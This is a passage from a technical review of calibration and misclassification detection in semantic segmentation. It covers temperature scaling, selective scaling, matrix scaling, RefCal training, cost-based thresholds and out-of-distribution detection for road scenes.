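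Better detection did not always come with better calibration. To measure misclassification detection, de Jorge and colleagues discarded the least confident pixels first and tracked how accuracy rose, on a scale where a random order scores 0 and a perfect order 100%. Local temperature scaling sharply improved this measure in bad weather, where it had also improved calibration most. Clustering barely improved calibration in the new conditions when fitted on Cityscapes alone, but it improved the detection of unfamiliar images. These images tended to fall into clusters with high temperatures, which were wrong for calibration but helped detection by lowering the images' confidence relative to Cityscapes images.

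### Recalibration with more information

Local temperature scaling can improve a ranking because it uses information that the original confidence lacks. The predicted class can also provide such information. In the earlier example, a model gives both "road" and "pavement" predictions a confidence of .80 but is right on 90% of the road predictions and 70% of the pavement predictions. Every pixel is tied, so AUROC is .50. Replacing the confidences with .90 for road and .70 for pavement corrects the calibration and raises AUROC to .66.

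*On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (Wang, Gong and Wang, 2022) introduces selective scaling, a calibration method that trains a classifier to predict which pixels the segmentation model has labelled wrongly and applies a higher temperature to them. It consistently beat the other calibration methods in the paper's tests, on familiar data and under domain shift. How well it works depends on how well the classifier separates wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones, which is what the ranking metrics measure.

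Wang and colleagues also justify the method with a weaker argument, that wrong predictions cause most of the miscalibration. They inferred this from finding much higher ECE on wrong predictions than on correct ones. But accuracy among wrong predictions is always 0, so ECE there is just the mean confidence, which can be high even for a perfectly calibrated model. Their ideal of full confidence for correct predictions and none for wrong ones requires confidence to separate the two perfectly, as well as being calibrated.

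More flexible corrections can also change the predicted classes. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces each logit with a weighted combination of all the logits, so a different class can end up with the highest logit. Kirscher and colleagues studied this in 2026 with several methods, each fitted on 50 images. The table shows results on Cityscapes for an ensemble of five networks with averaged logits. The class-conditional methods use a separate correction for each predicted class.

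| Correction | Pixels with a changed class | Dice score | ECE | Boundary-aware ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 79.4% | .058 | .170 |
| Temperature scaling | none | 79.4% | .012 | .079 |
| Matrix scaling | 3.8% | 73.4% | .045 | .156 |
| Class-conditional, unrestricted | 5.0% | 74.2% | .035 | .115 |
| Class-conditional, order-preserving | none | 79.4% | .035 | .079 |

When matrix scaling changed the predicted class, it turned a correct label into a wrong one about half the time and did the reverse 30% of the time. The order-preserving version avoids such changes. It has the same ECE as the unrestricted version and a lower calibration error near object boundaries, but temperature scaling is at least as good on both metrics. The restriction was more clearly harmful on aerial photographs of roads, where there are only two classes and the restricted version has few ways to adjust the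 scores.

"Order-preserving" here means preserving the order of the classes within each pixel. The order of pixels by confidence can still change, as it can with temperature scaling. Kirscher and colleagues evaluated calibration and segmentation quality but not error detection, so their results do not show whether the corrections improve AUROC. Comparing AUROC before and after correction would be clearest for methods that keep every predicted class, because changing a class can turn an error into a correct pixel and so change which pixels are positive.

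Kirscher and colleagues also recommend that a calibration method give the same result when a constant is added to all of a pixel's logits, because softmax ignores that constant. This makes sense for class probabilities, but it prevents the method from using some information that OOD detectors use, such as the size of the largest logit. They acknowledge that the constant may be useful for OOD detection. A system may therefore need calibrated probabilities for its class labels and a separate score for detecting unknown objects.

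### Training for refinement

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* tries to improve both refinement and calibration during training. Its method, RefCal, first trains an image classifier to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. It then trains the final layer with a standard calibration method. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, adding RefCal to ordinary training raised accuracy from 47.6% to 58.5% and AUC, the measure of refinement, from 94.0% to 96.2%. ECE fell from 21.7% to 13.8%.

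The paper argues that a model can improve both calibration and refinement, although some earlier work had taken the split of the Brier score into these two terms as evidence of a trade-off. One term has to rise as the other falls only if their sum stays constant, and a better model lowers the sum. The RefCal result supports this, but the large gain in accuracy makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

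The paper's results give limited support to its further claim that common calibration methods often reduce refinement. On both versions of CIFAR-100, only two of the seven calibration methods had a lower AUC than ordinary training. RefCal is also not always an improvement. Combined with MixUp, which trains on blends of images, it raised ECE on the standard CIFAR-100 from 5.5% to 27.0% and slightly lowered AUC.

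The RefCal paper defines AUC as the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one, but its reported values may instead measure how well the network separates the classes. They are around 98% on the standard CIFAR-100, while Jaeger and colleagues found about 87% for a network of similar accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold before deployment

Calibrated probabilities make it possible to choose a threshold from the costs of mistakes. If a false alarm costs F and a missed error costs M, flagging a pixel with error probability s is worthwhile when sM is greater than (1 − s)F, or

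$$s > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing an error is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold on the predicted probability of error is .05. Calculating this threshold doesn't require test labels, unlike finding the threshold for 95% recall, and the system can recalculate it whenever that ratio changes, for example when a car speeds up.

Calibration is less important for a single fixed threshold, because an engineer with labelled footage can look up the score at which 5% of pixels are wrong, whatever that score is. It becomes more valuable when the same threshold has to work in several conditions, such as the two cities in the AUROC section that needed different thresholds. If scores were calibrated within each city, a given score would mean the same probability of error in both.

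Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate performance on unlabelled footage, because the expected number of errors in a group of pixels is the sum of their error probabilities. The third detector in the table of Brier scores gives 200 pixels an error probability of .40 and 800 a probability of .025, so the expected number of errors is 80 in the first group and 20 in the second. If the detector flags the first group, its estimated recall is 80% and its estimated precision is 40%. The fourth detector's scores are half as large, so the expected numbers of errors are 40 and 10. Its estimated recall would still be right, but its estimated precision would be 20%, half the true value.

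All these uses depend on the calibration images resembling those seen after deployment. A temperature fitted in good weather may be far off at night, and familiar images don't show how often unknown objects will appear. *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (2023) raises this problem, noting that the best OOD detectors assume access to sample OOD images for calibration, tuning or extra training. It instead makes synthetic OOD data from familiar images and trains the segmentation model to have high entropy on that data.

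Training on synthetic objects can make a model less confident about unfamiliar things, but the designer chooses what share of the training pixels those objects fill. If they are far more common in the training data than unknown objects are on real roads, the model's probabilities of an unknown object will be too high, as in the example where .80 should have been .07. The same formula can correct for this difference in prevalence if it is known. It can't correct for synthetic objects looking different from real ones, so the threshold also needs testing on footage of real unknown objects that wasn't used to choose it.
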